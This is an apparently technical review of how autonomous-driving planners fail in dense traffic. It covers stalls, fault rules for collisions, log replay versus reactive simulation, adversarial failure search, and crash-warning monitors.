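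Freezing and inertia can look identical, but a tester can tell them apart by removing the other road users once the car has stopped. A frozen planner should then drive on, while a controller with the inertia problem may stay stopped. NoCrash timeouts in dense traffic could include cases of both.

### Shortcuts in current planners

The correlation behind the inertia problem persists, so a planner can still score well at imitation by copying the car's current motion. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) cites earlier findings that learned planners copy the expert's previous action or rely on the car's own speed and motion. In the paper's open-loop comparison, a small network that works from the car's own motion was off from the human path by 0.35 m on average, compared with 0.65 m for the planner of UniAD, a much larger system that learns perception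 and planning together.

The same shortcut could also cause crashes, because a planner that continues its current motion keeps a moving car moving. Look tested this kind of failure in HUGSIM, a simulator that renders camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds extra cars. He replaced UniAD's planner with each of 16 textbook planners, which follow hand-written rules, and left its perception unchanged. UniAD's own planner hit a standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, compared with 13 for the best textbook planner. The perception was therefore good enough to avoid many of these crashes, but the experiment doesn't show that a shortcut caused them.

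Textbook planners can creep too. All 16 collided less often per step than UniAD's planner. Two completed more of the route than it did, but the other 14 drove more slowly and completed less. One method barely accelerated from its starting speed of 1 m/s with the settings that Look had tuned on other data. A lower collision rate can therefore come from creeping, whether or not the controller is learned.

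Caution does not explain why the best textbook planner outscored UniAD's. On the simulator's 100-point driving score, it led by 14.6 points in scenarios where the two drove at nearly the same speed, but by only 4.0 where it was much slower. Driving slowly could even be a disadvantage. When another car steered at the ego vehicle, UniAD's planner had sometimes driven past before that car arrived, while the slower planner was still in its way.

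### Robotaxis that blocked streets

On public roads, stalled cars also obstruct the traffic behind them. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, and some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped at junctions. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came faster than staff could answer, and cars waited in the road.

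This kind of backlog grows quickly. Suppose cars send 20 requests a minute and staff can answer 15. After half an hour, 150 cars are waiting, and the next car to send a request will wait ten minutes. A test of a single car would not reveal the problem, because staff would answer its request at once.

In a filing to California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and staff had to retrieve the car after the rest. The total includes stops for ordinary congestion, and Waymo gave no figure for a normal day, so the filing doesn't show how many stalls the power cut caused.

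In a rough comparison, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, against six on the previous Saturday. The city considers its count too low because its staff put the emergency ahead of paperwork. The incidents also had effects that would not appear in a collision count. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late, and another blocked a fire engine on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold.

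These stalls came from a rule about when to ask for help and a shortage of people to give it, so they are weak evidence about inertia or freezing in the driving software. They do show that stalls in a fleet are not independent. Stanford CIS, a research centre at Stanford's law school, pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests for help and a way to mark an area as blacked out so cars there ask for help less often.

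After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic in San Francisco's Presidio park stranded dozens of Waymo cars, some of which ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). The city's mayor took the matter up with the state (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

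In July the cars stalled in traffic that was already dense, but in November traffic became dense because the cars had stalled. These cases look the same in a log that records only the density around a stopped car, so an analyst needs the density from before the car stopped to tell whether traffic caused the stall.

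## Collisions that are not the controller's fault

A driver waiting in a queue can still be hit from behind. If the approaching car is travelling at 10 m/s and the waiting driver accelerates at 3 m/s², the driver must set off while that car is at least 17 m behind to avoid being hit. The driver also needs 17 m of clear road ahead, but in a queue the next car is perhaps 3 m away.

In heavier traffic, a controller meets more drivers who might cause a collision it can't avoid. If one in 1,000 of the cars that come close causes a collision that no driver could avoid, a controller that meets 10 cars on a drive has about a 1% chance of such a collision, and one that meets 100 has about a 10% chance. This is an exposure effect, since the controller drives equally well in both cases.

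Simulators cause further collisions because many simulated cars do not react to the ego vehicle. *CaRL* (2025), which trains a planner by reinforcement learning, attributes most of the planner's infractions in CARLA to wrong turns, especially missed highway exits, and to scenarios in which other cars run red lights. In one example, a car that could not react to the ego vehicle ran a red light at high speed. The planner accelerated to get out of the way, but too slowly, and the car hit the ego vehicle from behind.

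### Fault rules and a hard case

Benchmarks use fault rules to avoid blaming the controller for such collisions. NAVSIM is a benchmark that tests a planner's path over four seconds of recorded traffic, in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*, list three kinds of collision that count as the ego vehicle's fault:

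1. The ego vehicle hits something stationary.
2. The front of the ego vehicle hits anything.
3. The collision involves the side of the ego vehicle while it is in an intersection or across more than one lane.

An at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian reduces the planner's score for the scene to zero. A single collision with a static object such as a traffic cone halves it, and a collision outside the three categories carries no collision penalty.

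The fault rules are easy to automate because they use only the point of contact, the position of the ego vehicle and whether the other object was moving. They leave out what the ego vehicle did beforehand, which matters if it brakes for no reason. Suppose the ego vehicle and a car 8 m behind it are both travelling at 12 m/s, and the ego vehicle brakes at 6 m/s². The driver behind reacts after one second and brakes equally hard, but still hits the ego vehicle 1.8 seconds after it started braking, at a relative speed of 6 m/s.

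NAVSIM would not count this collision as the ego vehicle's fault. The follower was too close, since a gap of 12 m would have been enough to avoid it. But the pointless braking also caused the crash, and a controller that regularly braked this way would be dangerous. A count of at-fault collisions would therefore miss an error that has no consequences on an empty road but becomes more dangerous as traffic gets denser.

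The rules can also be too harsh. The table compares them with the rules in AETHER, a 2026 simulator that counts a collision as the ego vehicle's fault unless the ego vehicle is standing still or a faster vehicle hits it from behind.

| Collision | Main cause | NAVSIM | AETHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ego vehicle brakes for no reason and the car behind hits it | Ego vehicle | Not at fault | Not at fault |
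| Another car cuts in too closely and the ego vehicle's front hits it | Other car | At fault | At fault |
| Another car drifts into the side of the ego vehicle, which is keeping its lane | Other car | Not at fault | At fault |
| Another car runs a red light and hits the side of the ego vehicle as it crosses a junction | Other car | At fault | At fault |

These cases are deliberately difficult, but all of them need a second car nearby, so they should be more common in dense traffic. Two studies with different fault rules could also report different at-fault rates for identical driving.

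### Log replay against reactive traffic

In log replay, a follower can hit the ego vehicle even if the ego vehicle never brakes. If the ego vehicle drives 2 m/s slower than the human driver did in the recording, a car that was 10 m behind the human will reach it in five seconds, and one that was 5 m behind will reach it in 2.5 seconds. Gaps are shorter in dense traffic, so log replay should create more of these collisions as density rises, even if the controller drives equally well.

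In *AETHER*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many collisions log replay creates. Their simulator rebuilds recorded streets in 3D and produces new camera images and laser scans as the ego vehicle moves. They tested four planners in 55 scenes held out of the simulator's training. Each planner drove each scene from three slightly different starting states, once in log replay and once in reactive traffic from each state, for up to 12 seconds per run. Four replay runs failed for technical reasons, leaving 656 pairs of episodes.

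In the reactive version, each recorded vehicle keeps to its original path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for car-following:

$$\frac{a}{a_{\max}} = 1 - \frac{v^4}{v_0^4} - \frac{(s^*)^2}{g^2}$$

Here $a$ is the vehicle's acceleration, $a_{\max}$ its maximum acceleration, $v$ its speed, $v_0$ its target speed, $g$ the gap ahead and $s^*$ the target gap. With the study's settings, the target gap is about 17 m for a car following another at a steady 12 m/s, and larger if the car is closing in. If the gap falls well below $s^*$, the last term dominates and the car brakes hard.

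The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision. Each planner drove 165 pairs, except TransFuser with 161.

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

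In log replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, depending on the planner, and most of these collisions were not the planner's fault. Reactive traffic cut the number of episodes with a not-at-fault collision from 195 to 9. The at-fault share of collisions therefore rose from 37% to 94%, although the planners and scenes were the same. A study that compared the mix of failures in two simulators could easily mistake this shift for a change in the controllers.

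In log replay, 98% of not-at-fault collisions with vehicles were rear-end collisions. Li and colleagues checked whether the ego vehicle had provoked them. It had braked harder than 4 m/s² in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases, and was standing still in 10%. Typically, the ego vehicle drove more slowly than in the recording, and the car behind kept its recorded speed and hit it.

Episodes with an at-fault collision rose from 113 to 139, or by 4 percentage points (95% interval −2 to +10). This is consistent with no change, though the number rose for all four planners. The reactive version adds cars when fewer than five moving vehicles are near the ego vehicle, which may explain the rise because there are more cars for the ego vehicle to hit.

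Masking may also explain the rise, but probably only part of it. The replay columns add up to more than the share of episodes with a collision, which suggests that some episodes continued after a first collision. If the first collision had ended every episode, masking would explain almost the entire rise, because the hazard formula used for NoCrash would give an at-fault hazard of 0.23 per episode in log replay and 0.24 in reactive traffic.

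### Where the at-fault collisions happened

The simulator may also cause some at-fault collisions, because its images get worse as the ego vehicle moves away from the recorded path. Li and colleagues therefore marked a moment of a drive as trusted only if the ego vehicle was within 2 or 3 m of the recorded path, depending on the planner, and within 10° of the recorded heading. They chose the distance limits so that a planner would still detect other road users at least 90% as well as on the recorded path. They measured detection for UniAD and VAD and used UniAD's limit for the other two planners.

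In reactive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened in trusted moments, ranging from 51% for VAD to 79% for TransFuser. Poor images could have contributed to the other 50 or so collisions. The study does not break down the at-fault collisions by crash type or by place, such as junctions and straight roads, so it can't show which driving skills the planners lacked.

### What the change of traffic shows about density

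In a further test on 20 scenes, Li and colleagues replaced all the recorded vehicles with three simulated ones. This changed whether a collision occurred in 52% of UniAD's episodes and 45% of TransFuser's, while repeating the test with nothing changed altered the outcome in only 5 to 6% of episodes. UniAD's driving score rose from 0.44 to 0.59 after the replacement.

The result fits the idea that sparser traffic is easier, but it does not isolate the effect of density, because the three vehicles also drove differently when they were not following recorded paths. To separate the two effects, one test could keep the reactive rule and remove a random half of the recorded vehicles, and another could keep every vehicle and change only the rule.

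Reactive traffic is also biased, because its drivers are never distracted and their formula has no reaction time beyond the simulator's quarter-second step. If a planner brakes for no reason, the simulated driver behind it will usually stop in time, so the error causes no collision to which a fault rule could apply. The 9 remaining not-at-fault episodes may therefore understate how often human drivers would hit cars run by these planners. Li and colleagues have not tested whether their reactive traffic matches real driving. A tester could give the simulated drivers human reaction times, including a few very slow ones.

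Reactive cars can also lead to unfinished routes instead of collisions. On nuPlan, another benchmark built from recorded drives, *CaRL* attributes some collisions to cars that don't react and others to abrupt movements by cars that do. Its planner had more trouble completing routes in the reactive version because simulated cars blocked the road.

### Testing a reference driver on the same routes

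Testers can get a rough measure of how hard a scenario is by running a reference driver, usually one that receives the exact positions of all road users, along the same routes as the controller. If the reference driver also fails, the scenario may account for part of the controller's failure rate.

CARLA's built-in autopilot follows hand-written rules and reads the simulator's internal data, so darkness and rain don't degrade its input. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) tested it on the NoCrash routes in two weather conditions. In both, it completed 100% of drives in empty towns and 99% in regular traffic. In dense traffic, it completed 86% and 83% of drives in the two conditions respectively in the training town, but only 60% and 59% in the new town.

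Chen and colleagues' controller, which drives from camera images, completed 39% of dense-traffic drives in the new town and weather, a failure rate of 61%. The autopilot's failure rate was 41%. Later results suggest that some of the drives the autopilot failed could have been completed, so the scenario may be to blame for fewer than 41 points of the controller's failure rate, and the controller for more than the remaining 20.

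*Affordance-based Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving* (2021) reports a learned controller that clearly beats the autopilot in dense traffic. *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach* compares several drivers that read the simulator's internal data. The table shows their percentage success rates in dense traffic in the new town.

| Reference driver | Familiar weather | New weather |
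|---|---|---|
| Autopilot used in an earlier study | 41 | 43 |
| Autopilot used by Chen and colleagues | 60 | 59 |
| Autopilot retuned for the 2021 study | 83 | 81 |
| Best driver trained by reinforcement learning | 83 | 87 |

If the best driver could complete 87% of drives, at most 13% were impossible. At least 48 percentage points of the camera controller's 61% failure rate would then be its own fault, more than twice the first estimate. These figures are only a guide because the studies used different versions of the simulator. A reference driver may also fail drives that a better one could complete, so the estimate of how many drives were impossible falls as reference drivers improve.

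The autopilot always brakes as hard as it can when it detects a hazard ahead. The 2021 study found that it was overcautious in dense traffic, often got stuck, and sometimes waited so long at a junction that it missed the green light and then drove through on red.

Total success rates also do not show which routes each driver failed on. It is better to pair the drives by route and count the routes on which only the controller failed.

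### Simulated traffic that jams

Some of the reference drivers' failures do come from the scenario. Surprisingly, the "busy" setting that the 2021 study added to avoid jams doesn't have fewer cars than the dense one:

| Town | Dense: vehicles | Dense: pedestrians | Busy: vehicles | Busy: pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1 | 100 | 250 | 120 | 120 |
| Town 2 | 70 | 150 | 70 | 70 |

In Town 2, these counts differ only in the number of pedestrians, which fell by more than half. In new weather there, the success rate rose from 81% to 91% for the retuned autopilot and from 83% to 95% for Roach, the study's main reinforcement-trained driver. Traffic density was 50 vehicles per kilometre in both settings, so it can't explain the improvement. The most likely reason is that fewer people stepped into the road, where they could be hit or hold up a line of cars.

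A time limit makes such jams look like failures of the controller. In NoCrash, the limit is the time a car would need to drive the route at 5 km/h. If traffic ahead stands still for longer than the limit allows, even a perfect driver will time out. A tester can detect this by recording whether the cars around the ego vehicle were also standing still and whether the road in front of it was clear.

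Graphics errors can also cause stalls. The version of CARLA used in the 2021 study sometimes drew reflections in puddles as black patches, which camera-based controllers often mistook for obstacles. One controller completed 88% of dense-traffic drives in its training town and weather, but 29% in the same town in new weather, where the faulty puddles appeared. It got blocked about 19 times per kilometre in the busy setting with both a new town and new weather. Roach, the reference driver, does not use a camera and never got blocked there, which shows that the controller was reacting to errors in its images and not to a real traffic jam.

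### Replaying the human driver

A recorded human drive can also serve as a reference. In *WorldOcc*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the ego vehicle follow the path that a human had driven through each of 150 scenes, and scored it from 0 to 1 for safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. The score was 0.864 when the other vehicles also repeated their recorded movements. It fell to 0.804 when a network trained to imitate normal traffic controlled some of them, and to 0.753 when the controlling network was instead trained to hit the ego vehicle.

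The collision part of the first score was 0.992, so the score is below 1 mainly because of comfort, road boundaries and unfinished routes. The two drops come from the changed traffic, but they don't measure unavoidable collisions. The reference follows a fixed plan and would not respond to a car that cuts in, so an attentive driver could have avoided some of these crashes.

WorldOcc's networks take over vehicles and people already in the recording, so they change how other road users behave without adding any. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of hostile road users from 1 to 16, with staggered starts, the reference's collisions rose from about 15 to 50 per 150 drives. The total number of road users stayed the same, so a study that records only density would miss this effect.

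The same change barely affected a simple planner that always drives straight ahead, whose collisions rose from 24 to 26 per 150 drives. Most of its drives ended because it left the recorded route, typically within about seven seconds, before many of the hostile road users could reach it. This is another case of masking, and it makes the worst planners look the least sensitive to traffic.

Replaying the human driver's path can also expose errors in the data. On a second dataset, the human path earned only 0.73 on the collision part of the score, although the original drives presumably included few crashes. NAVSIM reduces this problem by removing scenes in which the human driver scores below 80 out of 100. Dauner and colleagues explain that wrongly drawn outlines around other vehicles often cause these low scores. In the remaining scenes, human drivers had no at-fault collisions. But such a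 filter may also remove real close calls, which would make a test of dense traffic easier than driving in it.

### Robotaxi crashes by type

On public roads, other drivers do react, but imperfectly. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Waymo, compares the company's driverless cars with human drivers. It covers crashes up to January 2025, regardless of fault, and divides them into 11 types. Vehicle-to-vehicle intersection crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than for human drivers. Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly less frequent, as were single-vehicle and secondary crashes. The paper's summary does not list rear-end crashes among the types with a significant reduction. A robotaxi has less control over these,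 at least when it is the car in front.

The human comparison accounts for the type of vehicle, the type of road and the location, but not for traffic density. The crash reports that the US road-safety regulator requires from operators record the weather, lighting, type of road, speed, each vehicle's movement before the crash and the points of contact. They have no field for traffic density, although the written description may mention a queue. Neither source can therefore show whether robotaxis get hit from behind more often in heavy than in light traffic. Operators could report traffic density, since their cars already track the vehicles around them.

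## Finding failure modes that no one has labelled

A label such as "rear-end collision" can cover failures with different causes. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro et al., 2020) describes a simulated crash in which the car ahead stopped suddenly while turning. The planner braked, but then accelerated again and hit the car, because it only checked for other vehicles within a narrow angle. A crash caused by braking too late would get the same label, but the planner would need a different fix.

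Tests on labelled failures would not detect if one of these patterns replaced the other as traffic got denser. To find such patterns, an analyst can collect many failures and group the similar ones.

### Searching for failures

A good controller rarely fails, so random test drives produce few failures to group. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried two search methods on the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. This planner is rule-based rather than learned, but both methods treat it as a black box, so they would also work on a learned controller.

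In the test scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. At each time step, the search adds an error to the truck's estimate of the car's position. A noise model determines how likely each error is. For a car 50 m ahead, the standard deviation is 2 m along the road. If $\mathbf{x} = (a_1, \dots, a_T)$ is the whole sequence of errors in a run, the search aims for

$$p(\mathbf{x} \mid \text{failure}) \propto \mathbf{1}[\text{collision}]\; p(\mathbf{x})$$

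The first factor discards harmless runs, and the second favours errors that a real sensor might make.

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent that chooses the errors. Its reward at each step is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision} \\ -\alpha - c\,d_{\min} & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(a_t) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

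where $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the truck and another vehicle during the run. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence, so the best possible result is the likeliest sequence that causes a crash. The $d_{\min}$ term tells the opponent which harmless runs came close.

The penalty $\alpha$ determines how improbable a crash the opponent will still try to cause. Warner and colleagues set it to 5,000 in their main experiment, so the opponent scores higher by causing a crash even if that requires extremely improbable errors. In short trial searches, a penalty of 500 led to crashes in 45% of runs, and one of 10,000 in 96%.

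Diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS) has no opponent. It works in rounds:

1. Draw 500 random error sequences from the noise model and simulate each one.
2. Score each run by how close the truck came to another vehicle.
3. Keep the closest 30%.
4. Train a diffusion model to generate sequences like these.
5. Draw new sequences from the trained model and repeat.

DiFS learns a range of dangerous sequences, whereas AST tends to repeat the first pattern that works, a weakness called mode collapse.

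### Results on the truck planner

AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation below.

| Method | Evaluation runs | Runs with a collision (%) | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 2,000 | 0 | n/a |
| AST | 300 | 94.6 | −2,870 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1 | −1,491 |

The noise made a simple car-following planner crash in 40.1% of randomly sampled runs. But AST selected errors that cause crashes, so the 94.6% does not mean that the truck is dangerous. Judging by the log-probabilities, AST's crashes also required much less likely errors than the crashes DiFS found.

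DiFS found nine collisions. Warner and colleagues blamed the planner for five of them and classed the other four as unavoidable, because preventing those would have required braking harder than 7 m/s². This test may be too lenient on the planner, since a planner that reacts late can also end up needing to brake that hard.

The trained AST opponent caused a crash in every run of two further scenarios, in which the car cut in 5 m nearer or 5 m farther away. The weakness therefore does not depend on one exact distance. But both scenarios closely resemble the original, so they provide little evidence about cut-ins in heavier traffic.

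### From 300 failures to three patterns

To group the failures, Warner and colleagues took 300 crashes caused by the AST opponent and put each error sequence in one row of a table $D$. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions in which the rows differ most from their average $\mu$. With the first $k$ directions as the columns of $V_k$, each failure shrinks to $k$ numbers:

$$D^* = (D - \mu)\,V_k$$

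A standard algorithm called K-means then grouped failures whose numbers were close together, producing three clusters. The errors along the road varied more between failures than the errors across the lane, which followed much the same pattern in all of them. The components were largest just before the collision, which shows that the errors mattered most then.

The last step turns each cluster centre $z$ back into a full error sequence and replays it:

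$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mu + z\,V_k^{\top}$$

The replay is necessary because the average of several failures may not cause a failure itself. If half the sequences in a cluster shift the car left and half shift it right, their average does not shift it at all. The first three components explained only 40% of the variation between failures, so the centres also lose much detail. The centres still caused crashes in every scenario that Warner and colleagues tried.

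The replayed sequences also revealed a bias in the search. This crash requires an error to the left, but the AST opponent first pushed the estimate to the right, which did not help cause the crash. Part of the pattern therefore comes from the opponent rather than from a weakness in the planner. Since all 300 failures came from one opponent, the three clusters could be variants of a single attack. K-means also returns as many clusters as the analyst requests, so the grouping is more convincing if it reappears with another opponent and a different number of clusters.

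### More varied traffic exposes more kinds of crash

Another way to find new failures is to vary how the other cars drive. Nishiyama and colleagues tested a rule-based planner at a junction without traffic lights, alongside two cars driven by controllers trained by reinforcement learning. They compared a set of 50 controllers that drove alike with a set of 50 chosen to drive differently from one another. Each controller drove from 300 starting arrangements, which gave 15,000 runs per set in each scene.

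After each crash, they rewound the simulation by two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings of the planner. If none avoided the crash, a separate collision-avoiding controller took over.

| Scene | Other drivers | Crashes | Avoidable with other settings | Avoidable only by the other controller | No escape found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns across | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
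| Oncoming car turns across | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car crosses from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car crosses from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

With varied drivers, avoidable crashes rose from 72 to 138 in the first scene and from 12 to 155 in the second. The crashes also covered a much wider range of angles and positions. The number of cars stayed the same, so the extra crashes came from how the other cars drove.

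A crash with "no escape found" may still have been avoidable, because the collision-avoiding controller chose from 30 random actions at each step, and a better driver might have escaped more often. Some of these crashes were clearly not the planner's fault, though. In one group, the other car left its route and drove straight at the ego vehicle.

### Crashes that a careful driver would have avoided

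A search allowed to control other vehicles can produce many crashes of that kind. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the search with a test of responsibility. Its system, CARS, takes control of one vehicle near the ego vehicle and learns to approach the ego vehicle steadily and cause a collision. CARS reassesses at every step which vehicle poses the greatest threat, and it switched vehicles in 12 to 16% of runs.

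CARS then repeats the encounter with the other vehicle moving as before, but replaces the controller with a model of a careful, competent driver. This reference driver is based on the standard in UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The collision counts against the controller only if the reference driver avoids it. This differs from benchmark fault rules, which determine fault from the point of contact.

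By this standard, the controller was responsible for 88.7% of the collisions that CARS generated in city scenes, compared with 44.8% for the best competing generator. The result depends on which model is used as the reference driver. Two alternative models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and 73.8% of the collisions were avoidable under all three.

Without further training, CARS reached 76.4% on recordings of Chinese highway traffic and 57.5% on German roundabouts. The reference driver can only brake along the ego vehicle's original path, but avoiding a crash in a roundabout may require steering. Some of the roundabout crashes that the test classified as unavoidable may therefore have been avoidable. The three sets of recordings differ in road type as well as traffic, so the results do not show how density affects the share of avoidable crashes.

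### Comparing densities fairly

None of these studies searched the same scenario at several traffic densities. Comparing the number of failures found at each density would need care, because that number depends on the search as well as the controller. In the truck study's trial searches, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the share of runs with a crash from 96% to 3%.

Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, show that which search method finds more failures can depend on the traffic scenario. They compared two ways of controlling a car to make the vehicles behind it crash. In 1,000 samples, a method that repeatedly resamples around its best attempts found an average of 528 failures in a single-lane platoon and 118 on a multi-lane highway. Reinforcement learning found an average of 104 and 155. Judged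 by these counts, the platoon would seem over four times as dangerous as the highway under the first method, but less dangerous than the highway under the second.

A density comparison therefore needs the same search settings and the same number of simulated runs at each density. It should preferably use two different search methods and run each several times from different random seeds. A search can collapse onto a single failure mode, in which case the 300 failures it finds may be little more than repeats of one failure, so the analyst should treat each search as one observation.

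The noise model should stay the same too, but the analyst needs to adjust its probabilities before comparing them across densities. If the search adds errors to every nearby car, each extra car changes the total log-probability, even when all the errors are ordinary. The analyst can correct for this by comparing each failure's log-probability with those of random runs at the same density.

The goal of the search must also make sense at every density. In a slow queue, another car is always a metre or two away, so $d_{\min}$ hardly distinguishes a near miss from normal driving. The time until the two cars would collide at their current speeds is a better measure. Searching with either measure would not lead to stalls, so finding them needs a separate goal, such as minimising the distance the car travels.

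After the searches finish, the analyst describes every failure with the same measurements, such as the car's speed, its steering and the gap to the nearest vehicle over the last five seconds. For a stall, the five seconds can end when the car stops. The analyst should then pool an equal number of failures from each density and run PCA and clustering on the pool. If the analyst clustered each density separately, "cluster 2" in sparse traffic might not be the same kind of failure as "cluster 2" in dense traffic.

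Suppose the pool contains 150 failures from each density, and in one cluster the car brakes and then accelerates into the car ahead. If 15 of the cluster's failures come from sparse traffic and 75 from dense traffic, its share of all failures rises from 10% in sparse traffic to 50% in dense traffic. Replaying the cluster's central failure in sparse traffic would help explain the rise. If the controller still crashes, the weakness exists at both densities and the search just found it more often in dense traffic. If it doesn't crash, the failure probably depends on the surrounding cars.

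### Finding failures is not estimating their frequency

A cluster's share of the failures found by a search can differ from its share of failures on the road, because the search concentrates on failures that earn a high reward. Even if a cluster contains half of the failures found, those failures might require errors that almost never occur.

Random sampling from the noise model gives an unbiased failure rate but is slow. The truck's 2,000 random runs without a crash imply, with 95% confidence, a crash rate below about 0.15% for that scenario and noise model. Those runs took 26 hours. If the true rate were one in 100,000, finding one crash at that pace would take about 55 days on average.

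In principle, importance sampling can turn search results into a rate. If the search generates sequence $\mathbf{x}_i$ with probability density $q(\mathbf{x}_i)$, then over $N$ runs the estimate is

$$\hat{P}(\text{failure}) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\mathbf{x}_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)}$$

A crash that the search made 1,000 times likelier then counts as a thousandth of a crash. But over hundreds of time steps, the weights can differ so much that one run accounts for most of the estimate. The estimate also misses any kind of failure that the search never generates, so mode collapse makes the controller look safer than it is. For comparing traffic densities, it is more reliable to use the search to find failure modes and random runs to estimate how common they are.

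### Braking when plans disagree

A car on the road will also meet situations that no search has tried. Researchers have studied two warning signals for such situations. One is novelty, or how much the current situation differs from the training data. The other is disagreement between several models, or between several plans from one model.

In the early paper *Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020), several networks estimated the value of each action, and the controller switched to a safe action when their estimates differed too much. This removed all collisions in familiar situations and most in unfamiliar ones. *Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) tested a similar controller with cross traffic that moved faster than in training. A strict limit on how much the estimates could differ cut collisions to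 almost zero but increased timeouts.

A more recent planner, from *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025), shows the same trade-off. It generates 128 plans at each moment and brakes if the planned speeds vary too much. The paper tests it on two CARLA benchmarks, LAV and Longest6, and traffic is denser in Longest6.

| Benchmark | Braking rule | Vehicle collisions | Timeouts |
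|---|---|---|---|
| LAV (lighter traffic) | Off | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| LAV (lighter traffic) | On | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Longest6 (denser traffic) | Off | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| Longest6 (denser traffic) | On | 1.02 | 0.20 |

The rule reduced vehicle collisions by 14% in lighter traffic and 7% in denser traffic, but timeouts rose in both. These differences are small and may be partly noise. With a slightly stricter threshold, the benefit in denser traffic disappeared (1.11 collisions). The benchmarks also use different towns and routes, so density may not explain the weaker effect on Longest6, the denser benchmark.

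Disagreement was usually a sign of difficult traffic and seldom of an imminent crash. Wintel and colleagues inspected the 100 moments with the greatest disagreement on Longest6. In 83 of them, the car was interacting with other road users, but only 7 included a collision and another 9 showed unsafe driving.

### Do warnings come before failures?

Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, trained a small monitor to recognise the internal states of a planner that precede a failure. They tested it on three planners in CARLA, counting collisions, route deviations and missed red lights or stop signs as failures. At a threshold that raised false alarms in 5% of ordinary frames, the monitor warned of 50%, 73% and 71% of the three planners' failures within the two seconds beforehand. For those failures, the first alarm came 1.4 to 1.7 seconds ahead on average.

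Those thresholds were tuned on the test routes. With thresholds fixed in advance, the monitor caught 44% of the first planner's failures, while a simpler check of how much successive plans and controls changed caught 60%. Even a 5% false-alarm rate is high for a car that acts on the warnings, because it means three seconds of false alarm in every minute of ordinary driving.

Novelty can also precede a crash. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (*Forecasting the Past*, 2026) trained a network on 10,000 collision-free drives to predict the second half of a vehicle's recent path from the first half. The novelty score measures how strongly the network would have to change to fit the actual second half. When crashes by a driver trained with reinforcement learning were randomly paired with safe drives, the crash had the higher score one second before impact in 99.9% of pairs for merges, 96.1% for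 intersections and 95.8% for roundabouts.

Half of the drives in that test ended in a crash, which makes the monitor look more useful than it would be on the road. Suppose it catches 90% of crashes and gives a false alarm in 5% of safe drives. If one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, about one alarm in 56 is correct. If crashes are ten times as common in dense traffic, about one in seven is correct, assuming the false-alarm rate stays the same.

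### False alarms in dense traffic

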